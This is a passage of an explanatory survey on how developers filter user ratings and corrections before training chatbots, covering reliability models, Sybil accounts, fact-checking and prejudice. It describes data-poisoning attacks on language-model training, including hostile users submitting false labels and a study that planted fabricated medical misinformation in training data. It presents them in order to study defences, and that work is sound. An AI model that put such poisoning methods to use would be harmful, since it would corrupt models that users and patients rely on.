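Here *f* is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the user's other examples, and α sets how much the example itself counts. The filter removes examples that score below a threshold. Say α is 0.5 and the threshold is also 0.5. An example with an *f* of 0.6 scores 0.40 if its author averages 0.2, and the filter removes it. The same example from a user who averages 0.9 scores 0.75 and stays. Setting α to 1 ignores the user's record. (Ju and colleagues say in discussing their results that α = 0 does this, which contradicts their formula.)

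None of the cross-validated filters worked against users who sent only subtle unsafe messages and marked them safe. The combined filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. Helpers in this test wrote only ordinary messages, so the training data contained no subtle unsafe messages with correct labels. The classifier learned from some hostile examples that such messages were safe, so its predictions matched the false labels on the others. Its predictions probably also contradicted some helpers' correct "unsafe" labels. Example-level removal caught only 12% of the bad examples, and 71% of the examples it removed were good.

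Whole-user removal is harder to explain. It reportedly removed 63% of the bad examples and no good ones, yet the error rate rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the one-sided labels are part of the problem but don't account for this result.

### BlenderBot 3's users

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that crowdworkers judged 31% of the user messages they assessed to be bad, and 42% of those bad messages to be rude or inappropriate. People who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, and user-level filters rely on this pattern.

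Ju and colleagues tested the soft score on 527 of these messages from 81 conversations, using an existing safety classifier. The score identified bad messages better than example-level removal did at several values of α. But the test covered rude or useless messages rather than false ratings, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the filtered data.

People who are rude to a chatbot may still rate its answers honestly. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, examined 227,637 BlenderBot 3 conversations. They classed about 26% as adversarial, meaning a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Crowdworkers then judged samples of the bot's answers.

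| Bot answers that crowdworkers judged good | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the user liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Answers the user did not rate | 84.8% | 76.6% |

A like from an adversarial conversation still indicated a better answer, though more weakly than a like from other conversations. A filter that discards all feedback from rude users loses this information.

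Xu and colleagues also measured how much filtering out users improves a reward model. Trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the reward model identified good and bad answers with 80.7% accuracy. Removing all ratings from the filtered-out users raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers instead gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings gave 89.2%. Crowdworkers also labelled the test set, which favours a model trained on crowdworkers' labels. Even so, filtering users improved accuracy much less than paying for a smaller set of careful ratings.

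To train the final model, BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues discarded positive examples from any user who had written unsafe messages. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new model's answers good, compared with 85.3% for the original. The researchers made several changes at once and did not measure how much this rule contributed.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

When several people judge the same item, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is without knowing any of the right answers. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. Their model gives each person a set of probabilities for how they label items of each true type. It can therefore distinguish someone who makes mistakes of every kind from someone who calls nearly everything safe. The procedure goes back and forth between two unknowns:

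1. Guess the right label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each person's probabilities by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Use those probabilities to recalculate how likely each label is to be right, so that accurate people count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 uses the formula

P(*t* | all labels) ∝ P(*t*) × the product, over the people who judged the item, of P(that person's label | *t*),

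where *t* is a possible true label. Suppose that Ana, who is right 90% of the time, rates an answer good, while two users who are right 60% of the time rate it bad. If good and bad were equally likely beforehand, the weight for "good" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for "bad" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are 4 to 1 that Ana is right, although a majority vote would go against her. It would take six such opponents to outweigh her.

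By the same arithmetic, a user who is right only 10% of the time is as informative as Ana, because when this user rates an answer bad, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is good. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, uses this fact to defend against hostile users. Cross-validation depends on honest users outnumbering hostile ones, because otherwise the classifier learns the hostile labels. Ilagan instead has several users rate each message and fits a Dawid–Skene-type model, which reverses the labels of consistently hostile users rather than deleting them.

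It is hard to tell which users are hostile. If users split into two camps that give opposite labels, the data fits equally well with either camp being the hostile one. Ilagan resolves this by assuming that most messages are safe, reasoning that a decent chatbot produces safe messages more than half the time.

In Ilagan's simulations, 50 users labelled 200 messages, with five users assigned to each message. Hostile users made up either 50% or 90% of the total, and helpers made mistakes 5% of the time. In the most extreme case, where 90% of users were hostile and flipped 95% of their labels, a majority vote would get only about 2% of the messages right, but his method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. The method did badly when 90% of users labelled almost entirely at random, and was sometimes worse than a majority vote, because random labels have no pattern to reverse.

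The method requires a lot of work from users. Each of the 50 had to label about 20 messages, five times as many as if each message had needed only one label. The model also can't use labels from anyone who gives every message the same one. Most conversations with a chatbot are private and unlike any others, so a provider would have to show some users' conversations to other users, which Ilagan acknowledges is a privacy problem. The assumption that breaks the tie can also fail. If a model that learned the old time zone answered a batch of questions about the time in Almaty, most of its answers would be wrong, and the method would mistake the honest users for the hostile ones.

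### Users who judge different answers

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate reliability without asking two people to judge the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to one request and asks which is better. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model's answer more often than not, while someone clicking at random will pick it half the time. In their model,

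P(the user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η(μ − ½),

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, and a user with an η of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The filter only has to count choices and never reads the conversations.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, using a reward model in place of human judgement. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and used their choices for preference tuning. The table shows how often the tuned model beat the original.

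| Models that wrote the two answers | μ | No filter | Filter | Filter that knows true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, the filter has no basis for deciding which users to trust. In the other settings Cai and Li report, filtering added one to six points. Stricter thresholds helped when many users were careless, but when most were attentive, removing more than a few users left too little data.

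The tests assume that μ is the same for everyone, which is doubtful for real users. Someone who picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time might be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with a μ of 1, and it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. If the stronger model tends to write at length, a careful reader who likes short answers, as many WildChat users do, will look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users and estimating μ for each group. Grouping wouldn't stop the hotel owner, who could choose carefully every time and cheat only when an answer mentioned his hotel.

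The Dawid–Skene model applies directly when paid annotators have judged the same pairs of answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, fitted it to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They dropped pairs that the model judged to be ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. The model classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, so the method discards many contested pairs. After preference tuning on the remaining pairs, Llama-3-8B scored 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, compared with 35.6% without the method. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

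This improvement may not all come from knowing who is reliable. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were a person. Scores mostly rose there too. The researchers argue that ratings differ systematically across the six positions, but dropping and downweighting contested pairs may help even when the reliability estimates are poor.

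### New accounts

A user-level filter has little evidence about a user who has rated only a few answers, and most users rate few or none. Only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users gave any feedback. Huang and colleagues found that the annotators with the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref were mainly people who had labelled very few examples. Their scores were low because the estimates were unstable, so a filter that removed them would have done so without good evidence that they were careless.

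Whether a filter admits newcomers depends on whether it requires evidence that they are attentive or evidence that they are careless. Cai and Li's formal rule keeps a user only if the chance that the user is attentive enough is at least 95%. In a population similar to one of theirs, 80% of users are almost fully attentive (η = 0.98) and the rest mostly click at random (η = 0.2), with μ = 0.74. A newcomer therefore starts with an 80% chance of being attentive. Choosing the stronger model's answer once raises this to 84%, and it takes six such choices in a row to pass 95%. A typical attentive user, who sometimes prefers the weaker model's answer, would need about 20 choices. The opposite rule, which removes a user only when the chance of carelessness is 95%, would admit nearly all newcomers, including new hostile accounts.

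A compromise is to start each user's estimated accuracy at the average for all users and let their own record gradually replace it. If the average user is right 80% of the time, the developer can treat each new account as if it had already given eight right ratings and two wrong ones. One wrong rating then lowers the estimate only to 73%, while 50 wrong ratings out of 100 lower it to 53%.

To decide which users to trust, the provider must know which examples came from the same account. A company that separates chats from user IDs, as Anthropic does, would have to filter the data before separating them or replace each ID with a pseudonym.

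### One person with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, a term the computer scientist John Douceur introduced in 2002, one participant uses many identities. This undermines the Dawid–Skene calculation, which treats each user's errors as independent. Suppose the hotel owner opens ten accounts, each with an estimated accuracy of 60%. If all ten contradict Ana, the odds are more than 6 to 1 against her. If the model counted them as one person, the odds would be 6 to 1 in her favour. The damage also grows each time the procedure is repeated, because the accounts appear to have been right and gain more weight.

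Looking for accounts that behave alike can also flag honest people, because those who see the same thing often report the same thing. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that the content of reports is not enough, in general, to determine whether they are independent. Identical reports may come from independent observations, and very different ones may be reworded copies of a single observation.

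*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses simulated hospitals to show how an attacker can exploit this. Each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients' data and sends in only the resulting changes. When the system averaged these changes, five fake hospitals, a third of the participants, were enough to ruin the model. More robust rules, such as taking the median, worked only while the fakes were in the minority. Once each fake added its own random noise, the fakes looked less alike than the honest hospitals, whose patients had the same diseases. A scheme that adjusted each participant's weight then raised the five fakes' share of the total weight from a third to all of it.

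Fake accounts can dominate an open system that doesn't check identity. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) covers ratings of AI agents in a public blockchain registry. The analysis flagged 96.3% of the ratings on one network as coming from linked fake accounts. On another, it flagged 92.6% of the ratings with a declared proof of payment and the same share of those without any evidence. Declaring a payment made no difference because reviewers could enter anything in the payment field. A chatbot provider can see more than was available in this registry, such as payment cards and login patterns. Capping each account's contribution, one of the defences against poisoning, depends on making accounts hard to multiply.

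### Reliable users with minority views

Filters based on agreement tend to penalise people who disagree for good reasons. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three of these filters on two datasets. Other checks had already identified the spammers in both, meaning people who answer without doing the task properly. In one dataset, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and 19 were spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom were spammers.

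The filters often removed honest people with unusual opinions and kept the spammers. On the harmful-language data, two of the filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of people. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine participants. Because 5% of 123 people is only six, at least 13 of the 19 spammers would remain at that level.

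Fleisig and colleagues found that most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and that the few who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Many filters instead assume that spammers answer at random. If most messages are safe, someone who marks every message safe will agree with the majority more often than a thoughtful person who finds some of them offensive. If the people who disagree come mainly from one group, these filters will also make more errors on that group.

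According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement when they collected ratings for an early assistant in 2022. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and banned a few who did very poor work. They hoped that a large and diverse set of ratings would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

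Another option is to check whether people answer consistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that someone with a real opinion should give similar answers to equivalent questions, even if few others share that opinion. In two datasets of ratings of AI answers and prompts, they found that inconsistency was skewed in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. This shows that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but not that the new verdicts are better. A consistently hostile user would pass the test, and so would someone who misunderstood the question the same way each time. Cai and Li add that a chatbot provider can't easily use such tests, because it doesn't choose what people ask and can't require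 them to rate the same thing twice.

Disagreement can also mean that one user knows something the others don't. Suppose the first Almaty user, who correctly changes 6 p.m. to 5 p.m., has a new account with a neutral average of 0.5. A classifier that learned the old time gives the correction a score of 0.1. With α at 0.5, the soft score is 0.30, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes the correction. The second user, whose phone is out of date, has an average of 0.9. The same classifier gives this user's false correction a score of 0.8, so its soft score is 0.85 and the filter keeps it.

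## Checking whether users' claims are true

To catch the false correction from the user with the outdated phone, a filter has to check the claim itself. It splits a message or an answer into factual claims, decides which ones evidence could settle, looks for that evidence and compares the claims with it. It can then keep the training example, correct it, hold it until better evidence turns up, or drop it.

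### Splitting an answer into claims

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, built a filter of this kind for fine-tuning data. They started with 3,468 opening requests from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. For each request that called for factual knowledge, the model to be fine-tuned, Qwen 3 4B, wrote a long answer. GPT-4o-mini split the answer into claims, checked each one against passages from Wikipedia, and rewrote the answer using only the claims the passages supported. If too little was left, the new answer was a refusal. The filter checked a model's answers, but the steps would be the same for users' corrections.

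The researchers then fine-tuned the model and fact-checked what it wrote about 500 varied subjects (the WildHalu test) and 500 people. The table shows the share of its claims that evidence supported, with the number of supported claims in brackets.

| Answers used for training | Varied subjects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 76.6% (8,059) | 36.0% (5,061) |
| Written by the model, unchecked | 73.0% (7,882) | 34.0% (5,066) |
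| Written by the model, checked and rewritten | 80.1% (7,842) | 42.3% (3,663) |

Checking made the model more accurate, but the model also wrote less. Its biographies contained 28% fewer supported claims than those of the model trained on human answers. Part of the gain in accuracy came from an extra step in which the model expanded its first answer before the check. Without that step, the shares were 79.2% and 37.8%.

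Splitting messages into claims is hard because people write for a reader who has seen the conversation. For example, "It's been 5 since the change" is useless as a search query, so the filter has to turn it into "When it is noon in London in January, it is 5 p.m. in Almaty". Becker and colleagues rejected one splitting tool because it often produced claims with pronouns that referred to nothing.

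Small error rates also add up over a long answer. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of accurate claims, an answer with 16 accurate claims has only a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of passing without a rejection. A filter that drops any answer with a rejected claim would lose more than half of these accurate answers. Removing only the rejected claims would preserve much more of the accurate text.

### Four claims about Almaty

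The table shows how the filter might handle four messages from users.

| Message | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "No, it's 6 p.m. there" | Current time-zone data contradicts it | Drop the correction and keep the model's "5 p.m." as the target |
| "It's been 5 p.m. since the clocks changed" | Current time-zone data supports it | Keep it, with "5 p.m." as the target |
| "My sister's office there closes at 4" | None that the filter can find | Hold it, or move it into the request |
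| "Changing the clocks was a mistake" | People disagree | Check the factual parts and leave the verdict open |

The first two messages are easy to check only if the filter finds the right evidence. Every page written before Kazakhstan changed its clocks gives the old time, so a filter that retrieves ten pages and counts their answers may find eight that give 6 p.m. It should prioritise a regularly updated source, such as a time-zone database, and compare the dates of the others. The developer should also store the date of the check with the training example, since the answer could change again before the next model comes out, possibly months later.

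A claim can be true even if the filter finds no evidence for it. About half of the subjects in WildHalu have no Wikipedia page, so a filter that relied on Wikipedia alone would fail to confirm many true statements about them. The sister's office hours are even harder to confirm, because perhaps only a few dozen people know them. If the model needs the hours to answer the user's question, the developer can put them in the request, as with the vegan recipe, and train the model to reason from them. The model then learns to use the hours without learning them as a fact about offices in Almaty. Other unrecorded claims matter to the public, such as a report that a museum closed last week. Holding those claims makes sense, because a public source may confirm them before the next update cycle.

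A user's message can mix fact and judgement. A user might argue that setting the clocks back an hour made the sun set an hour earlier by the clock, which is true, and that this outweighed the benefits. Evidence can confirm the first claim but can't settle the second.

### Corrections a judge model could not have made

Many filters use a judge model to pick the better of two answers instead of searching for evidence. This takes less work, but the judge may lack the same information as the model that made the mistake. This problem is central to the dispute over noise in user feedback.

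Liu and colleagues took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one using the user's complaint and one using only the original request. In conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a reward model preferred the replacement informed by the complaint only 19% of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, still no better than chance.

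They also fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replacement answers of each kind. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and to 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat conversations.

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
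|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests, complaint not used | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint not used | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than before any training (26.0). Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

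In their 2026 reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that judge models fail to detect its usefulness. To have cases with a known right answer, they took 500 hard questions, mostly on programming, maths and logic, with answers by OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash inserted an error in each answer in four ways: it swapped a cause with its effect, deleted a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. It also wrote a short correction like one a user might send. The researchers added 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. Two models then revised every faulty answer, once with the feedback and once without.

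A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the revisions in two ways. It first read the feedback and checked whether each revision had addressed it. Then, without the feedback, it chose the better of the two revisions. The last column below covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so a good judge should have chosen the fixed one every time.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed answer |
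|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% of 205 |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 43–49% | 78–81% | 81% of 574 |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

(The ranges are there because the paper gives two sets of figures for Qwen3-8B.)

The judge did worst on problems where Gemini 3 Flash, a model nearly as capable, could not fix the error alone. To test whether a model judges less accurately when it cannot fix the error itself, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. It chose the fixed answer 88% of the time when it had fixed the same error without help, and 72% when it had needed the feedback.

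Yet the judge could detect the planted errors when nothing else differed. It chose o3's original answer over the damaged copy at least 96% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways, and those made without feedback tended to change the style more than the content. The judge seems to have favored the more polished style despite the errors, which it missed.

The results for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors because the judge agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations. Some of the cases behind the 34% and 54% may therefore not have been fixes. The 55% for planted errors is better evidence, and it is still a poor result.

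The reply explains part of what Liu and colleagues found. Their reward model also chose between answers without seeing the complaint, and its preference changed a great deal when the complaint was included. But the reply tests revised answers without training a model on them, so it can't show that the drop on WildBench wasn't real. GPT-4's grading may have been flawed, or training on complaints may have made the models worse at long tasks.

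A judge model used as a filter will tend to reject corrections that it could not have made itself. Developers can reduce the problem by showing the judge the disputed claim and the evidence for it instead of two complete answers.

### Checking medical claims against a database

In medicine, researchers have tried checking claims against a knowledge graph instead of relying on the judge's memory. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Alber and colleagues tested one in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where they work, the researchers inserted AI-generated medical misinformation into the Pile, a popular dataset for training language models. One fabricated article was about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

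In one study, corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to make models significantly more likely to produce harmful medical content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions and no change in scores on standard language benchmarks. NYU Langone adds that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models also failed to identify the corrupted ones.

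The knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, was 85.7%. Together these figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless. (The review gives 81.3%, which doesn't quite fit the other two numbers.)

The researchers used the graph to screen what the models wrote, but the same accuracy would not be enough to clean training data. If half of the passages in their test were harmful, the filter must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In a collection with one harmful passage in 100,000, it would throw away nearly a quarter of the good data, and only about one in 25,000 flagged passages would be harmful. The filter would work better on a small set of medical corrections in which errors are common, with a person reviewing what it flags. Someone would still have to keep the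 graph current, because a filter that treats every missing link as false will reject a doctor's report of a newly approved treatment.

### When true facts make a model less accurate

Training on perfectly fact-checked data can still make a model less accurate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on true answers to simple questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first collected 170 answers from the model for each question, using ten different sets of worked examples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.

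The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, it began to get other questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned).

Accuracy is a percentage, and both quantities in brackets are shares of the whole training set. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about four points. In the actual experiment with half the examples unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. When every example was unknown, accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

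Stopping early avoided most of the damage, but mainly because the model had not yet learned the new facts. Removing the unknown examples also worked. A third remedy was to replace their answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, and this accuracy held up over longer training. But it got about 36% of all the questions right, compared with 43% for the model that always answered.

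None of these remedies suits user corrections, because each keeps the new fact out of the model. A correction is valuable because the model was wrong, so a training set of good corrections will consist largely of facts that Gekhman and colleagues would class as unknown.

They tested only one model, but later researchers found the same effect in others and looked for its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. The model's accuracy on other facts it had known before training fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts.

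The new facts seem to interfere with old facts about similar things. After the researchers taught a model that Bergadena, an invented city, was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the realistic names with random codes, the model lost almost none of its old knowledge, even after a million new facts, so a shortage of storage space can't explain the mistakes.

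Their remedy lets the model learn the facts. They train it briefly on known facts, freeze a copy, and then continue with the full set while minimising

prediction error + λ × difference from the frozen copy.

The second term measures how far the model's probabilities for each word have moved from the copy's, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new ones. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and answers, the drop in accuracy shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7. The method looks promising for corrections, but the frozen copy still gives a higher probability to "6 p.m.", so a developer would need to check that the model had learned the new answer.

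The mix of new and familiar facts matters, as well as the number of new ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes, including a university and a year of birth, for *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They taught a model about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about the attributes. When all the examples for one attribute were about unfamiliar people, accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. A few new facts did marked harm if the set contained no familiar facts of the same kind, and much less if it did. Adding some familiar facts near the end of training also helped. A developer with a batch of time-zone corrections could therefore add questions about cities whose time the model already gets right.

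Becker and colleagues tried the opposite approach, removing from human-written answers every claim outside the model's existing knowledge. They asked the model five questions about each claim, each question twice. They kept a claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. After training on the filtered text, 84.2% of the model's claims about varied subjects had support, compared with 76.6% after training on the unfiltered answers. The model also refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4.

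This filter would remove the true correction from Almaty. If asked the time there five times, the model would answer 6 p.m. each time, so the filter would class "5 p.m." as unknown. A developer who wants both benefits could filter ordinary fine-tuning data this way and handle corrections separately. Becker and colleagues think further pre-training or a database that the model searches when it answers is better suited to adding new facts. A database also makes it easy to replace the entry if Kazakhstan changes its clocks again.

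### Claims on which people disagree

Databases can't settle questions of opinion, such as whether Kazakhstan should have changed its clocks. Taking a majority vote among users would teach the model the opinion of whichever side uses the chatbot more. An alternative is bridging-based ranking, which favors answers that people on both sides find helpful.

Suppose ten people rate two answers about seasonal clock changes from 0 to 1, and nine of them dislike the changes. A one-sided answer against the changes gets 0.9 from each of the nine and 0.1 from the tenth. Its average is 0.82, which beats a balanced answer that gets 0.8 from everybody. The simplest bridging method, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes for work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, ranks each statement by its lowest approval in any group. If the nine and the tenth count as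 separate groups, the balanced answer wins by 0.8 to 0.1.

That method needs to know who belongs to which group. Community Notes, the system on X that lets users attach explanations to misleading posts, works the groups out from the ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, from when X was still Twitter. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

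rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this user is. The viewpoints of the user and the note are *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The last variable, *i*ₙ, is the remaining helpfulness that leniency and shared opinions don't explain. The system finds the values that best reproduce all the past ratings, without anyone specifying the sides in advance.

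In the example, let μ + *i*ᵤ be 0.3 for everyone, and let the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. The one-sided answer fits *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 0.4, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. The balanced answer fits *i*ₙ = 0.5 and *f*ₙ = 0. Under the rule in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, counts as unhelpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or lower, and otherwise needs more ratings. Only the balanced answer counts as helpful, however many people join the larger camp.

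Wojcik and colleagues found in surveys that people of differing politics rated the selected notes as more helpful than those chosen by a simple supermajority. On Twitter, people who saw the notes were significantly less likely to share the annotated posts.

The system is slow and selective. X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*. Meta, which adopted the algorithm in 2025, publishes 6%. Much of the delay is deliberate, because the model pulls each score toward zero until enough ratings arrive. For a note with *k* ratings,

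*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97),

where *r* is the average of what is left of each rating after subtracting the other terms. A note with an *r* of 0.6 scores 0.32 after ten ratings and needs 18 to pass 0.40. Many notes never get there. Laprevotte found 178,783 whose ratings were good enough but too few. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from eligible users after the first day.

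A chatbot provider would have an even greater shortage of ratings, since usually only one person reads each answer. Showing each answer to many users would raise the privacy problem that Ilagan acknowledges. A provider might manage this for a few hundred well-known disputes, but hardly for every argument that comes up in a chat.

The way users are sorted into sides is also crude. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's version places users and notes on a single line, to avoid reading patterns into sparse data. If that line mostly separates the American left from the right, it may reveal little about which time zone a user in Kazakhstan favours. An answer could then win support from both ends of the line and still offend one side of the time zone dispute.

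Agreement across a divide is evidence that a note is accurate, but not proof. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Those notes often cite high-quality sources, which raters can check. People who disagree about politics can still make the same mistake when they have no source to check. If most phones in Almaty had missed the update, both camps would have rated "6 p.m." as helpful.

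## Finding prejudice and skew in user data

Fact-checking removes little prejudice, because much of it is never stated as a claim that evidence could contradict. In conversations about Almaty, prejudice might get into the data in three ways. A traveller writes that all Kazakh taxi drivers are thieves. Other travellers give a thumbs-up to an answer that tells them to watch their driver closely, although they would have disliked the same advice about Zurich. And most people who ask about the city are visitors, so the data contains little of what its residents would ask or say.

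Deleting the traveller's sentence removes only the prejudiced statement. The thumbs-up stays in the data and still makes the suspicious answer more likely, although neither contains an offensive word. Deleting the sentence also doesn't add the missing conversations with residents.

### Prejudiced statements

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely a message is to be offensive. To build one, a developer has people label thousands of messages as offensive or acceptable, then trains a model to predict their labels. When used as a filter, the classifier scores each new message and drops those above a threshold, such as 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more offensive messages but also removes more acceptable ones.

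Stereotypes often contain no offensive words, so a classifier needs separate labels to learn them. StereoSet, a public collection of 4,229 examples, has such labels. One example begins "He is an Arab from the Middle East" and offers three continuations: one calls him a pacifist, one says he is probably a terrorist, and one is an unrelated remark about a dog. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used the collection to test reward models, but the same labels could train a classifier. That classifier might still miss a stereotype about taxi drivers in Almaty if its training data had none like it.

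Classifiers also confuse making a prejudiced claim with reporting or criticising one. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how this leads them to remove replies that argue against hate speech. Someone who writes "My guide said all the drivers here are thieves, which is nonsense" repeats the whole prejudiced claim to reject it. If a filter drops this message but misses a politely worded complaint about Kazakh drivers, the remaining data becomes more prejudiced. The paper proposes teaching models the distinction explicitly.

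It isn't clear how often quotation causes the error. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed quoted passages from replies that opposed hate speech and replaced common slurs with the word "person". The replies' average toxicity scores hardly changed, so some people who oppose hate speech are probably rude themselves. But this check would not have removed the guide's claim, because the traveller paraphrased it and used no slur.

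In chat data, it also matters who wrote the offensive words. Developers often fine-tune a model only on the answer, using the user's messages as context, as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) do at Meta in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. A model trained this way doesn't learn to write the traveller's sentence, but it learns how to respond to it. If the response calmly disagrees, the conversation is a good training example, which a filter would lose by dropping every conversation with an offensive message. Scoring the answer separately from the user's message avoids this loss, but the classifiers will still tend to flag harmless messages in minority dialects.

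### Testing ratings with matched pairs

A single thumbs-up doesn't reveal whether the user would have approved of the same answer about another group. Users almost never rate two such versions, so researchers test a reward model that has learned from many ratings:

1. Take a request and an answer.
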